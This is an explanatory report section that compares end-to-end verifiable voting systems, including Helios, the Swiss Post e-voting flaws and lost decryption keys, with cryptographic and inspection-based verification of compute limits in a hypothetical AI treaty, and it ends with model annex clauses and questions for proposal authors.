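Election officials have had to make cryptographic verification work with ordinary voters, fixed deadlines and passwords kept in safes. Since 2004, 15 Swiss cantons have let some voters cast ballots online in over 300 trials, according to the Swiss Federal Chancellery, although the early systems gave voters little to check. Verifying an election resembles verifying an AI agreement because people must be able to detect a rigged count even if the authority running the election is dishonest, and nobody may see how anyone else voted.

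### How voters can check a secret count

A voting system is end-to-end verifiable if people can check every stage without trusting the machines. *End-to-end verifiability* (2015) divides this into three checks:

- Cast as intended: the voter can check that her encrypted ballot contains her choice.
- Recorded as cast: she can check that this encrypted ballot is on a public list.
- Tallied as recorded: anyone can check that the announced result is the correct count of the ballots on the list.

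Postal voting lets voters verify less. A voter can see what she puts in the envelope, but she cannot check that officials recorded it unaltered, as *Towards Verifiable Remote Voting with Paper Assurance* (2021) points out.

Helios is an internet voting system used by universities and professional societies. It works as follows:

1. Several trustees each create a private key, and combine the matching public keys into one public key for the election.
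2. The voter's computer encrypts her ballot and shows her a hash of the result. She can then cast the ballot or spoil it. If she spoils it, the computer must reveal the random number it used, so she can check on another device what the ballot contained. She then votes afresh.
3. Helios publishes the encrypted ballots on a web page, called the bulletin board, where she can look for her hash.
4. After voting closes, the trustees decrypt the total and prove that they did so correctly.

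The second step catches a computer that alters ballots because the computer has to commit to the encrypted ballot before the voter reveals whether they will spoil it. If voters spoil and check one ballot in 20 at random, malware that alters 100 ballots has a 0.6% chance of going unnoticed. If they check only one in 1,000, that chance rises to 90%.

The trustees can decrypt the total without decrypting any single ballot because the encryption is homomorphic. The earlier number game, which used remainders on division by 23, can serve as a toy election. The private key is 6, and the public key is 8, the remainder of 5^6. To encrypt a vote v (1 for yes, 0 for no), the voter's computer picks a random r and publishes the remainders of 5^r and 8^r × 5^v.

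| Voter | Vote | r | Published pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | 3 | 10 and 7 |
| B | No | 4 | 4 and 2 |
| C | Yes | 2 | 2 and 21 |
| D | Yes | 6 | 8 and 19 |
| All four, multiplied together | | | 19 and 20 |

Anyone can multiply the pairs. The trustees then calculate that 19^6 leaves a remainder of 2, and divide 20 by 2 to get 10. Since 5^3 also leaves 10, there were three yes votes. Each voter's computer must also prove that v is 0 or 1. Otherwise, a single voter could enter 50 votes. These zero-knowledge proofs take only a few operations per ballot, so the overhead that makes proofs of training require so much computation hardly matters here.

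Helios leaves several problems unsolved. Someone could add ballots for people who never voted, so observers also need what *RemoteVote and SAFE Vote* (2021) calls eligibility verifiability, often provided by publishing a list of everyone who voted. According to *Public Evidence from Secret Ballots* (2017), Helios also lacks collection accountability, so a voter whose ballot goes missing has no evidence to convince anyone else. It doesn't protect voters from pressure either. According to *Evaluating e-voting* (2016), its designers made this clear by adding a "coerce me" button, which emails the vote and the details needed to check it to any address the user chooses.

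Public elections have usually adopted only some of these checks. The electoral commission of Victoria, Australia, ran a verifiable system called vVote alongside paper voting that had no comparable proof. *vVote* (2014) therefore acknowledges that the verification does not extend to the announced result.

Estonia has offered internet voting in nationwide elections since 2005, and more than half of voters in the 2023 parliamentary election voted online. Voters can use a phone to check which vote the server received, so malware would have to infect two devices to hide a change. Only a few per cent of online voters make this check. Voters can also vote again, and the last vote replaces earlier ones, which helps people who voted under pressure. Estonia has no public board of encrypted ballots, so the public has to rely on auditors to check the count.

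### The Swiss flaws of 2019 and the reviews that followed

In February 2019, the Swiss authorities invited hackers to attack a new online voting system from Swiss Post and the company Scytl, and more than 3,000 took part. On 12 March, researchers reported a serious flaw they had found by reading the source code, according to Swissinfo's *Hackers uncover ‘significant’ flaw in Swiss Post e-voting*. The same researchers reported a second flaw later that month. Both flaws affected universal verifiability, which lets anyone check the count.

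*How Not To Prove Your Election Outcome* (Haines, Lewis and colleagues, 2020) traces the failures to mistakes in implementing cryptographic components. These mistakes meant that someone could alter votes and still produce a "proof" of a correct count that passed verification. A missing constraint in the code for a proof of training would have the same effect. The Chancellery reviewed how it certified such systems. By mid-2019, Swiss Post and the canton of Geneva had withdrawn their systems, which left Switzerland without online voting.

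The replacement has had much more scrutiny. Swiss Post published a new system in stages during 2021 and set up a permanent bug bounty programme. According to the Chancellery's page *Examination of systems*, it has commissioned independent examinations of the protocol, software and operations since July 2021, along with attempts to break in. One of these, *Examination of the Swiss Post Internet Voting System* (Haenni, Koenig and Locher, 2026), covered five releases issued between June and December 2025. Reviewers of treaty software would also have to keep examining new releases, because each update could introduce a new flaw.

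Swiss Post offers up to 250,000 francs to anyone who can manipulate votes without detection. Its 2026 test brought in 85 reports. Swiss Post confirmed six and rated one "high", the second most serious of four grades. It says nobody has yet found a critical flaw, which is encouraging, though Swiss Post is assessing its own system.

Online voting returned in June 2023, four years after the withdrawal. A treaty that relied on proofs of training would also have to allow time for this kind of review.

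### Two ballot boxes that nobody could open

In autumn 2025, the International Association for Cryptologic Research (IACR), the main professional body for cryptographers, used Helios for an election to fill seven posts. Decrypting the result required keys from all three trustees, and one of them lost his. The association called the loss "an honest but unfortunate human mistake" and said the outcome was technically impossible to obtain, in a statement quoted in Schneier's *IACR Nullifies Election Because of Lost Decryption Key*. It had to hold the election again.

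In the toy election, the trustees could hold 1, 2 and 3, which add up to the private key, 6. Each trustee raises 19 to the power of their number, which gives 19, 16 and 5, and the product of these leaves 2, as before. Without the second trustee's value, the other two could not finish the calculation if the numbers were hundreds of digits long, because nobody could guess the missing value.

The IACR has since decided to require only two of the three keys, NDTV reports. A simple way to do this is to make the secret the height of a straight line at zero. If the secret is 6 and the line rises by a random amount, say 4, at each step, the three trustees receive the heights 10, 14 and 18. Any two of them can draw the line and recover the 6, but a single point is consistent with every possible secret. The change also means that two trustees who collude can decrypt individual ballots, which previously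 took all three.

A few months later, the Swiss canton of Basel-Stadt had a similar failure. Officials there need two passwords to open the electronic ballot box, one held by the administrators and one by the electoral board. On 5 March 2026, three days before a national vote, the canton warned that it might have lost access to the administrators' password. It had three USB sticks for accessing that password, and a spokesman told Swissinfo that none of them worked, although staff had entered the correct code. The canton never counted 2,048 votes, most of them from citizens living abroad.

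The Chancellery blamed irregularities in how the canton had handled the sticks. Prosecutors opened a criminal investigation on an initial suspicion of electoral fraud, and Basel-Stadt suspended online voting until the end of 2026. The Canton of Neuchâtel's *Incident à Bâle-Ville* (2026) describes how five other cantons reviewed their own procedures. Their sticks irreversibly erase the data after ten wrong codes, so this protection against theft can also lock out the owners. As a short-term remedy, the cantons now store an extra copy of the administrators' password on an offline computer in a safe. This makes a loss less likely but adds another copy that could be stolen.

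An AI treaty might require encrypted training records that inspectors open only after a dispute. If two rival states each held half of the key, either could block an investigation by claiming to have lost its half by accident, and the other could not disprove it. Adding a neutral third party and letting any two of the three open the records would remove that veto, but the neutral party and one state could then work together to read the other state's secrets. The treaty could instead treat a lost key as a failed inspection, which would be harsh on an honest state but would give everyone a reason to keep backups.

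### Altered ballots that voters didn't notice

A ballot-marking device is a touch-screen computer that prints a paper ballot, which the voter should read before a scanner counts it. If malware alters the printout, only the voter can notice, because a recount will confirm the wrong vote.

In 2019, Bernhard, McDonald and colleagues at the University of Michigan tested whether voters notice when a machine prints the wrong vote on their ballot (*Can Voters Detect Malicious Manipulation of Ballot Marking Devices?*). They set up mock polling places in two public libraries and had the machines change one race on every printed ballot. The 241 participants thought they were testing how easy the machines were to use.

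| What the researchers added | Participants | Examined the ballot | Told a poll worker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 91 | 39.7% | 6.6% |
| A sign above the scanner | 30 | 13.3% | 6.7% |
| A reminder at check-in | 30 | 46.7% | 6.7% |
| A remark at the scanner that the paper is the official record | 25 | 92.0% | 16.0% |
| A question at the scanner about whether they had reviewed every choice | 31 | 38.7% | 12.9% |
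| A list of candidates to vote for, plus the remark | 13 | 100% | 38.5% |
| A list of candidates to vote for, plus the question | 21 | 95.2% | 85.7% |

The groups were small, so the exact percentages are uncertain. But most people in the ordinary setting missed the change, as did many who looked at the ballot.

Suppose the margin is 1% and each polling place has 1,000 voters. An attacker has to switch about five votes per polling place to change the outcome. If 6.6% of the affected voters complain, officials receive about one complaint for every three polling places and may attribute it to voter confusion. Five of the 44 participants who reported a change in the exit survey thought it might have been their own mistake. If 80% of affected voters complained and corrected their ballots, the attacker would have to alter about 25 ballots per polling place, and each polling place would receive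 about 20 complaints.

People can find such errors. Kortum (2022), in *Can Voters Detect Errors on Their Printed Ballots?*, required participants to compare their ballots with a list of the candidates they had been asked to choose, and they made four mistakes in 1,440 contests. But in a study of a real polling place described by Appel, half the voters didn't inspect their ballots, and the other half spent an average of 3.9 seconds on 18 contests.

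Experts disagree about the remedy. Wallach (2019), in *On the security of ballot marking devices*, argues that officials can audit the devices well enough to gain confidence in them. Bernhard and colleagues doubt that testing can rule out altered printouts, and recommend hand-marked ballots until real elections show that voters check the printed ones. Their doubt seems justified if malware can recognise a test and behave correctly during it.

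### Evidence outside the computer

In 2006, the computer scientists Ronald Rivest and John Wack proposed a standard called software independence. A voting system meets it if an undetected change or error in its software can't cause an undetectable change or error in the outcome. The software may still have bugs, but people must be able to detect any bug that changes who wins without relying on the software. Hand-marked paper can meet the standard because the voter makes the record without a computer. Helios also meets it, according to *Public Evidence from Secret Ballots*, because voters can spoil ballots and check them. Whether a ballot-marking device meets it depends on voters reading the printout.

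Proofs of training could come closer to the same standard if separately written software on other machines replayed some of the proved steps.

Paper ballots also help only if someone checks them. In a risk-limiting audit, officials examine randomly drawn ballots until they have strong evidence for the reported winner. If the evidence stays weak, they count all the ballots by hand. The risk limit is the largest chance that the audit will confirm a wrong result.

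Suppose a candidate reportedly won 60% of the vote in a two-way race, and the risk limit is 5%. One common method starts with a score of 1. The auditors multiply it by 1.2 for each sampled ballot that supports the reported winner and by 0.8 for each that supports the reported loser, and they stop when it reaches 20. If the election was actually a tie, the average factor is 0.5 × 1.2 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 1, so the score doesn't grow on average, and it has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching 20. The chance is even smaller if the reported winner actually lost.

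If the reported result is right, the audit checks about 150 ballots on average, whether the election had 100,000 voters or 100 million. When the winner has only 51% of the vote, it checks about 15,000. A treaty verifier could likewise check more samples when a developer's declared compute is close to the limit, and do a full replay if doubts remain. The full replay would cost about as much as the original training run, whereas a hand count is cheap compared with another election.

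An audit can't correct errors in the paper records it relies on, though. In *Ballot-Marking Devices (BMDs) Cannot Assure the Will of the Voters*, Appel, DeMillo and Stark (2020) stress that paper provides no assurance unless it accurately records what voters expressed. Officials also have to keep anyone from removing or adding ballots before the audit.

### One developer instead of many voters

Individual checks work in elections because, as *Towards end-to-end verifiable online voting* (2019) notes, only the voter knows her own vote. She also knows whether she voted at all. An attacker who changes a thousand ballots can't tell which of the thousand voters will check, and many of them support the candidate hurt by the changes.

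A training run has nobody in that position. The developer supplies the data, the starting weights and the record, and no outsider knows what the 40,000th batch should contain. A book's author knows its text, but not whether the developer used it. Employees may know, but they are few and depend on the developer for their jobs.

If a voter freely chooses a candidate, that choice is the correct input, and the voting system only has to preserve it. A training dataset can be false even when it is preserved exactly, so proofs of training have a source-integrity gap that elections largely avoid.

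Elections also have the advantage of an electoral register. If 4,900 people voted but the board shows 5,000 ballots, anyone can see that something is wrong. The closest equivalent for AI is a register of chips, but chips can change hands or cross borders without anyone updating it, so verifiers also need to monitor data centres physically.

### Where training is easier to check

Verifying AI training is easier than verifying an election in some respects. A large country may open tens of thousands of polling places for a single day and staff many of them with temporary workers. Far fewer clusters can train a leading model, and they stay in the same place for years. Inspectors can get to know each one, and an agreement can allow weeks for a check that an election office would have to finish overnight.

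AI training also has far more money available for each check than elections do. The estimates for sampled proofs suggest that $2 million might be about 2% of the price of a large training run, while no election office could spend that much to verify one ballot box.

Voting systems also have to stop a voter from proving how she voted, or someone could buy or force her vote. This makes it harder to give her useful evidence that her vote was counted correctly. A developer under a treaty is supposed to prove what it did, so it can show inspectors everything except its secrets. A verifier can also repeat a training step exactly, which isn't possible with a voter's decision.

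Professional inspectors should perform checks more reliably than voters do, although Basel-Stadt's staff were professionals too. Using a computer to compare hashes avoids lapses in attention, but people still have to inspect the seals, look after the keys and follow up mismatches. An inspectorate could measure its staff's reliability much as the Michigan team measured voters' reliability, by planting known errors and counting how many are reported. If inspectors checked records by hand and caught 60% of the planted errors, they would need about 765 random samples, instead of 459, for a 99% chance of detecting a violation in 1% of the records.

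## Assessing one treaty clause from start to finish

Suppose two rival states have agreed on this clause and now need an annex on how to verify it:

> No party trains a model above 10^26 FLOP outside registered sites, and every model above it passes an agreed test before deployment.

No treaty contains this clause, but a US executive order used the same threshold, 10^26 FLOP, until the order was revoked in 2025, as Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues mention. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites a recommendation that the EU raise its own threshold to this figure. About 7,900 H100s running at 40% of their top speed could complete a run of this size in a year. The run would cost roughly $260 million at the same price per FLOP as the $100 million run in earlier sections.

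The parties first have to define some of the clause's terms. A developer could do 9 × 10^25 FLOP of training at a registered site and another 2 × 10^25 somewhere else, and neither part would exceed the threshold. The clause should therefore count all the training that leads to a set of weights, and require all of it to take place at registered sites if the total will exceed 10^26. If "deployment" means only release to the public, a government could use an untested model in secret. The sample rules in *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* require approval for internal use as well.

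### Six claims in one sentence

A verifier who certifies that a party has kept to this clause makes six separate claims. The costs in the table are estimates or come from models smaller than those the clause covers.

| Claim | What cryptography could prove | Commitment and deadline | Cost | Evidence still needed | Violation left undetected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which sites and chips exist | Each listed chip holds its registered key | List of keys, made during the first inspection | Little computing, mostly inspectors' time | Chip counts, cameras, sales records, intelligence | A site that nobody listed |
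| How much each computed | Sampled jobs match the recorded traffic | Hashes of the traffic, made as it passes | Target of under 10% of the hardware's cost | Network taps, enclosures, power meters | Work that fits into the unexplained remainder |
| What each run did | Sampled steps follow the committed program | Program, data and starting weights before the run; intermediate values at every step | $5 to 26 million during training, plus $6.4 million to prove 459 steps | Network taps, guards | A single false step, more than 99% of the time |
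| Which model the verifier tested | The tested weights match the end of the monitored run | Final weights, before the verifier picks the questions | 14 to 16 hours on one A100 to commit to 405 billion weights | A reliable record of the run | A weak stand-in, if the run went unmonitored |
| What it scored | The committed model gets this score | Weights and grading program, before the verifier picks the questions | 36 hours on one A100 for 1,000 short texts and 13 billion weights | Experts to write the test and perhaps grade it | A dangerous ability that the test doesn't reveal |
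| Which model the developer deployed | Sampled answers came from the tested weights | Hashes of the answers, made as the model gives them | 13 hours on one A100 for 60 answers and 13 billion weights | Access to internal systems, interviews with staff | A copy running where nobody takes samples |

Proving the model's score already takes fairly little computation. Liang and colleagues needed 131 seconds for a model with 13 billion weights and a text of 512 tokens, although their proof covers only some of the operations. Even if the time grew in proportion to the number of weights, proving the scores of a model with 405 billion weights on 1,000 such texts would take 47 days on one A100, or about half a day on 100 of them. But this method scores how well the model predicts a given text, and a test in which the model writes long answers or uses software would need a larger proof. The developer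 also sees the questions after committing to the weights, so the verifier needs new questions for the next model.

These claims are useful only if they are about the same model. A developer might submit a weak model for testing, and checking that it has the declared size wouldn't reveal this. Xia and colleagues point out that a provider can keep a large model's architecture but choose weights that reduce the computation to that of a much smaller model, and the proof will still be valid. The tested weights must therefore match those from the monitored run.

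However, the verifier can't establish this by comparing two hashes. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues build a Merkle tree over the floating-point weights, while Liang and colleagues use a different kind of commitment to a copy rounded to integers. Combining the two systems would also require a proof that one set of weights is a rounded copy of the other.

Accounting for computation gets harder as a party acquires more chips. Baker and colleagues suggest a margin of half the rule's threshold, which would allow 5 × 10^25 FLOP of unexplained work a year. That is about 4% of the capacity of 100,000 H100s, but only 0.4% of the capacity of a million. Estimates of utilisation are unlikely to be accurate to within 0.4%, so a party with a million chips would probably also have to accept traffic limits or memory wipes. A developer could also reach the threshold of 10^26 FLOP by using the full allowance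 two years in a row.

For unlisted sites, cryptography offers nothing. The roughly 5,300 smuggled GPUs mentioned earlier could reach 10^26 FLOP in about 18 months.

### An annex that claims too much

An enthusiastic drafter might propose this:

> 1. Each party will prove in zero knowledge that it has trained no model above 10^26 FLOP outside registered sites.
> 2. Secure chips will report all computation at registered sites, which makes undeclared training impossible.
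> 3. For every model above the threshold, the developer will publish a cryptographic proof that it trained the model as declared.
> 4. The developer will run the agreed test under homomorphic encryption and so prove that the model is safe to deploy.
> 5. Since these proofs reveal nothing and require no trust, inspectors will not need access to any site.

### The annex rewritten accurately

The numbers in this version are placeholders that negotiators would have to settle.

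> 1. *Sites.* Each party registers every site with more than 500 AI chips. Inspectors count the chips, record their keys and return without warning. They also receive chip makers' sales records.
> 2. *Computation.* The verifier's network taps hash the traffic at each registered site. Each party accounts for its chips' work, leaving less than 5 × 10^25 FLOP a year unexplained across all its sites.
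> 3. *Training.* Before a run that may produce a model above 10^26 FLOP, the developer commits to the program, the data and the starting weights. It commits to every step during the run. Afterwards the verifier picks 459 steps at random, and the developer proves them or replays them in a guarded room. If all are correct, the verifier reports 99% confidence that less than 1% of the steps are false.
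> 4. *Testing.* The developer commits to the final weights and proves that they match the end of the run. The verifier chooses the questions only after that. It certifies the score but makes no statement about safety.
> 5. *Deployment.* Any use outside the team that trained the model, including use by a government, is deployment. The verifier picks random answers from the taps' records, and the developer proves that the tested model gave them. A model that is trained further needs a new test.
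> 6. *Failures.* A developer that cannot open a commitment fails the check. The parties investigate other mismatches in agreed stages before either alleges a violation.
> 7. *Limits.* These checks can miss unregistered sites, a small number of false steps, and abilities that the test does not reveal. The parties will also use interviews, protected whistleblowers and their own intelligence.

**Sites.** Nobody can supply the proof that the first version demands, because a party that had trained a secret model would not declare it. The new article relies on counting chips, which Scher and Thiergart think inspectors could start immediately if they had access to the data centres. Exempting sites with fewer than 500 chips saves effort, but 16 unregistered sites with 499 H100s each could reach the threshold in a year. Sales records may show that this many chips are missing.

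The phrase "report all computation" is inaccurate because a current chip's signed report covers only its firmware and settings. The accurate version relies on network taps instead and replaces "impossible" with a limit on unexplained work. If a party can't keep its unexplained work below that limit, the verifier can report this without having to prove that a secret run took place.

**Training.** "Trained the model as declared" suggests that the proof covers every step, which would cost about $260 billion at a 1,000-fold overhead. The new article states how many steps the verifier checks and how much confidence this gives. Checking 4,603 steps would lower the share of false steps that might go unnoticed from 1% to 0.1%. Proving those steps would cost about $64 million at the $14,000 per step that Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate, while replaying them would cost about $12 million if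 the run has 100,000 steps. Either method would probably miss a swap of weights at a single step, although the low-compute test by Choi and colleagues might catch it.

Homomorphic encryption would hide the test questions from the developer but wouldn't show which model answered them. The accurate version uses commitments and a proof instead. It also drops the word "safe", because a proof can show only that a model got a certain score. Scher and Thiergart warn that the science of such tests is still at an early stage, so even a correct score may be a poor measure of how dangerous the model is.

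The first version of the clause had no check after the test, so a developer could have deployed any model. Proving sampled answers closes most of this gap. A method that needs less computation may also be possible. Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues (2026) describe one in *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference*. It puts a model's intermediate values in a Merkle tree and opens only those along randomly chosen paths. They tested it on Llama-2-7B, a language model with 7 billion weights. But opening a value shows it to the verifier, so a developer would want to know how much a series of checks reveals.

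**Trust and failures.** "Reveal nothing" is wrong for a system like Liang and colleagues', where the auditor knows the model's architecture. "Require no trust" is wrong because the parties must trust the taps and the people who guard them. The article on failures is new because chips make random errors, and a treaty that treated every mismatch as cheating wouldn't last long. Refusal to cooperate can be treated more strictly. Baker and colleagues note that nuclear inspectors can presume a violation when a state refuses, and that an agreement could make the refusal itself a violation.

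### An annex that rules out zero-knowledge proofs

A sceptical drafter might go wrong in the opposite direction:

Zero-knowledge proofs multiply the computation needed for training by 500,000. The parties will therefore not use these proofs or the commitments they require. Instead, inspectors will replay sampled training steps at a neutral site.

The figure of 500,000 is probably hundreds of times too high, and it matters only for proving an entire run. Still, preferring replay doesn't weaken the annex against hidden sites, where proofs don't help. The preference is also reasonable because replaying one step of the $260 million run would cost about $2,600, less than a fifth of the estimated price of proving that step.

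But replay requires the weights. If a party refuses to let them into a room that its rival helps to guard, the verifier cannot check the run, the test score or the deployed model under the annex. It would have to trust the developer even on a score that one GPU could prove in a day and a half. Replay also convinces only the states that took part. Other states could check a proof themselves, and Liang and colleagues' proofs take less than half a second to verify.

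Refusing commitments does the most lasting damage. Replay needs them too, because a developer that hasn't committed to its record can rewrite it before inspectors arrive. Even if sampled proofs are ready by mid-2029, nobody could apply them to a 2027 run unless the developer had committed to its record at the time.

Commitments add overhead, perhaps more than the 0.5 to 1.5% that Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate for hashing. Xia and colleagues describe a fine-tuning system that commits to the values passing between blocks of the model, and it slowed training by 11 to 36%. For a model with 14 billion weights, it also stored 179 to 304 gigabytes for every 2,048 training examples. The parties would need to measure the overhead on a real run before making commitments compulsory.

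They should also choose the hash function with later proofs in mind. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that checking one Merkle path inside a proof takes about 1,500 constraints with a hash designed for use in proofs and about 150,000 with SHA-256.

Faulty code is a better reason for caution than cost. Xia and colleagues found that a reworked public version of zkLLM still accepted a proof after they changed the weights, because the code didn't tie the weights to the claim. An annex could therefore require commitments from the start, use replay for now, and accept a proof instead once experts from both sides have tried and failed to forge one.

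### Questions for the author of a proposal

| Question | An answer that should satisfy | An answer that should not |
|---|---|---|
| What exactly does the proof state? | "Here is the relation, and here is the condition that stands for each word of the clause." | "It proves that the developer complied." |
| When does the developer commit, and to what? | "To the data before training and to the weights before it sees the test. A tap ties the record to the machines." | "Nobody can alter the records afterwards." |
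| What is the largest computation that anyone has proved this way? | "One pass of a model with 13 billion weights. The rest is our estimate, and these are the assumptions." | "Our proofs take milliseconds." |
| What would your samples miss? | "One false step in 100,000, almost always." | "We detect cheating with 99.99% probability." |
| Whom or what must each side trust? | "Its own devices, the guards and the inspected cabling." | "Only mathematics." |
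| How would you find a site that nobody registered? | "Not with proofs. We rely on sales records, intelligence and whistleblowers, and estimate that 5,000 chips could stay hidden." | "Every chip signs a report." |
| Who has tried to forge a proof with this exact code? | "Teams from both sides. Here are the flaws they found and the repairs." | "The protocol has a security theorem." |
| If you reject proofs, how will you check a model whose weights you may not see? | "For now we can't, so we require commitments that would let us do it later." | "Proofs are too expensive, so the question doesn't arise." |
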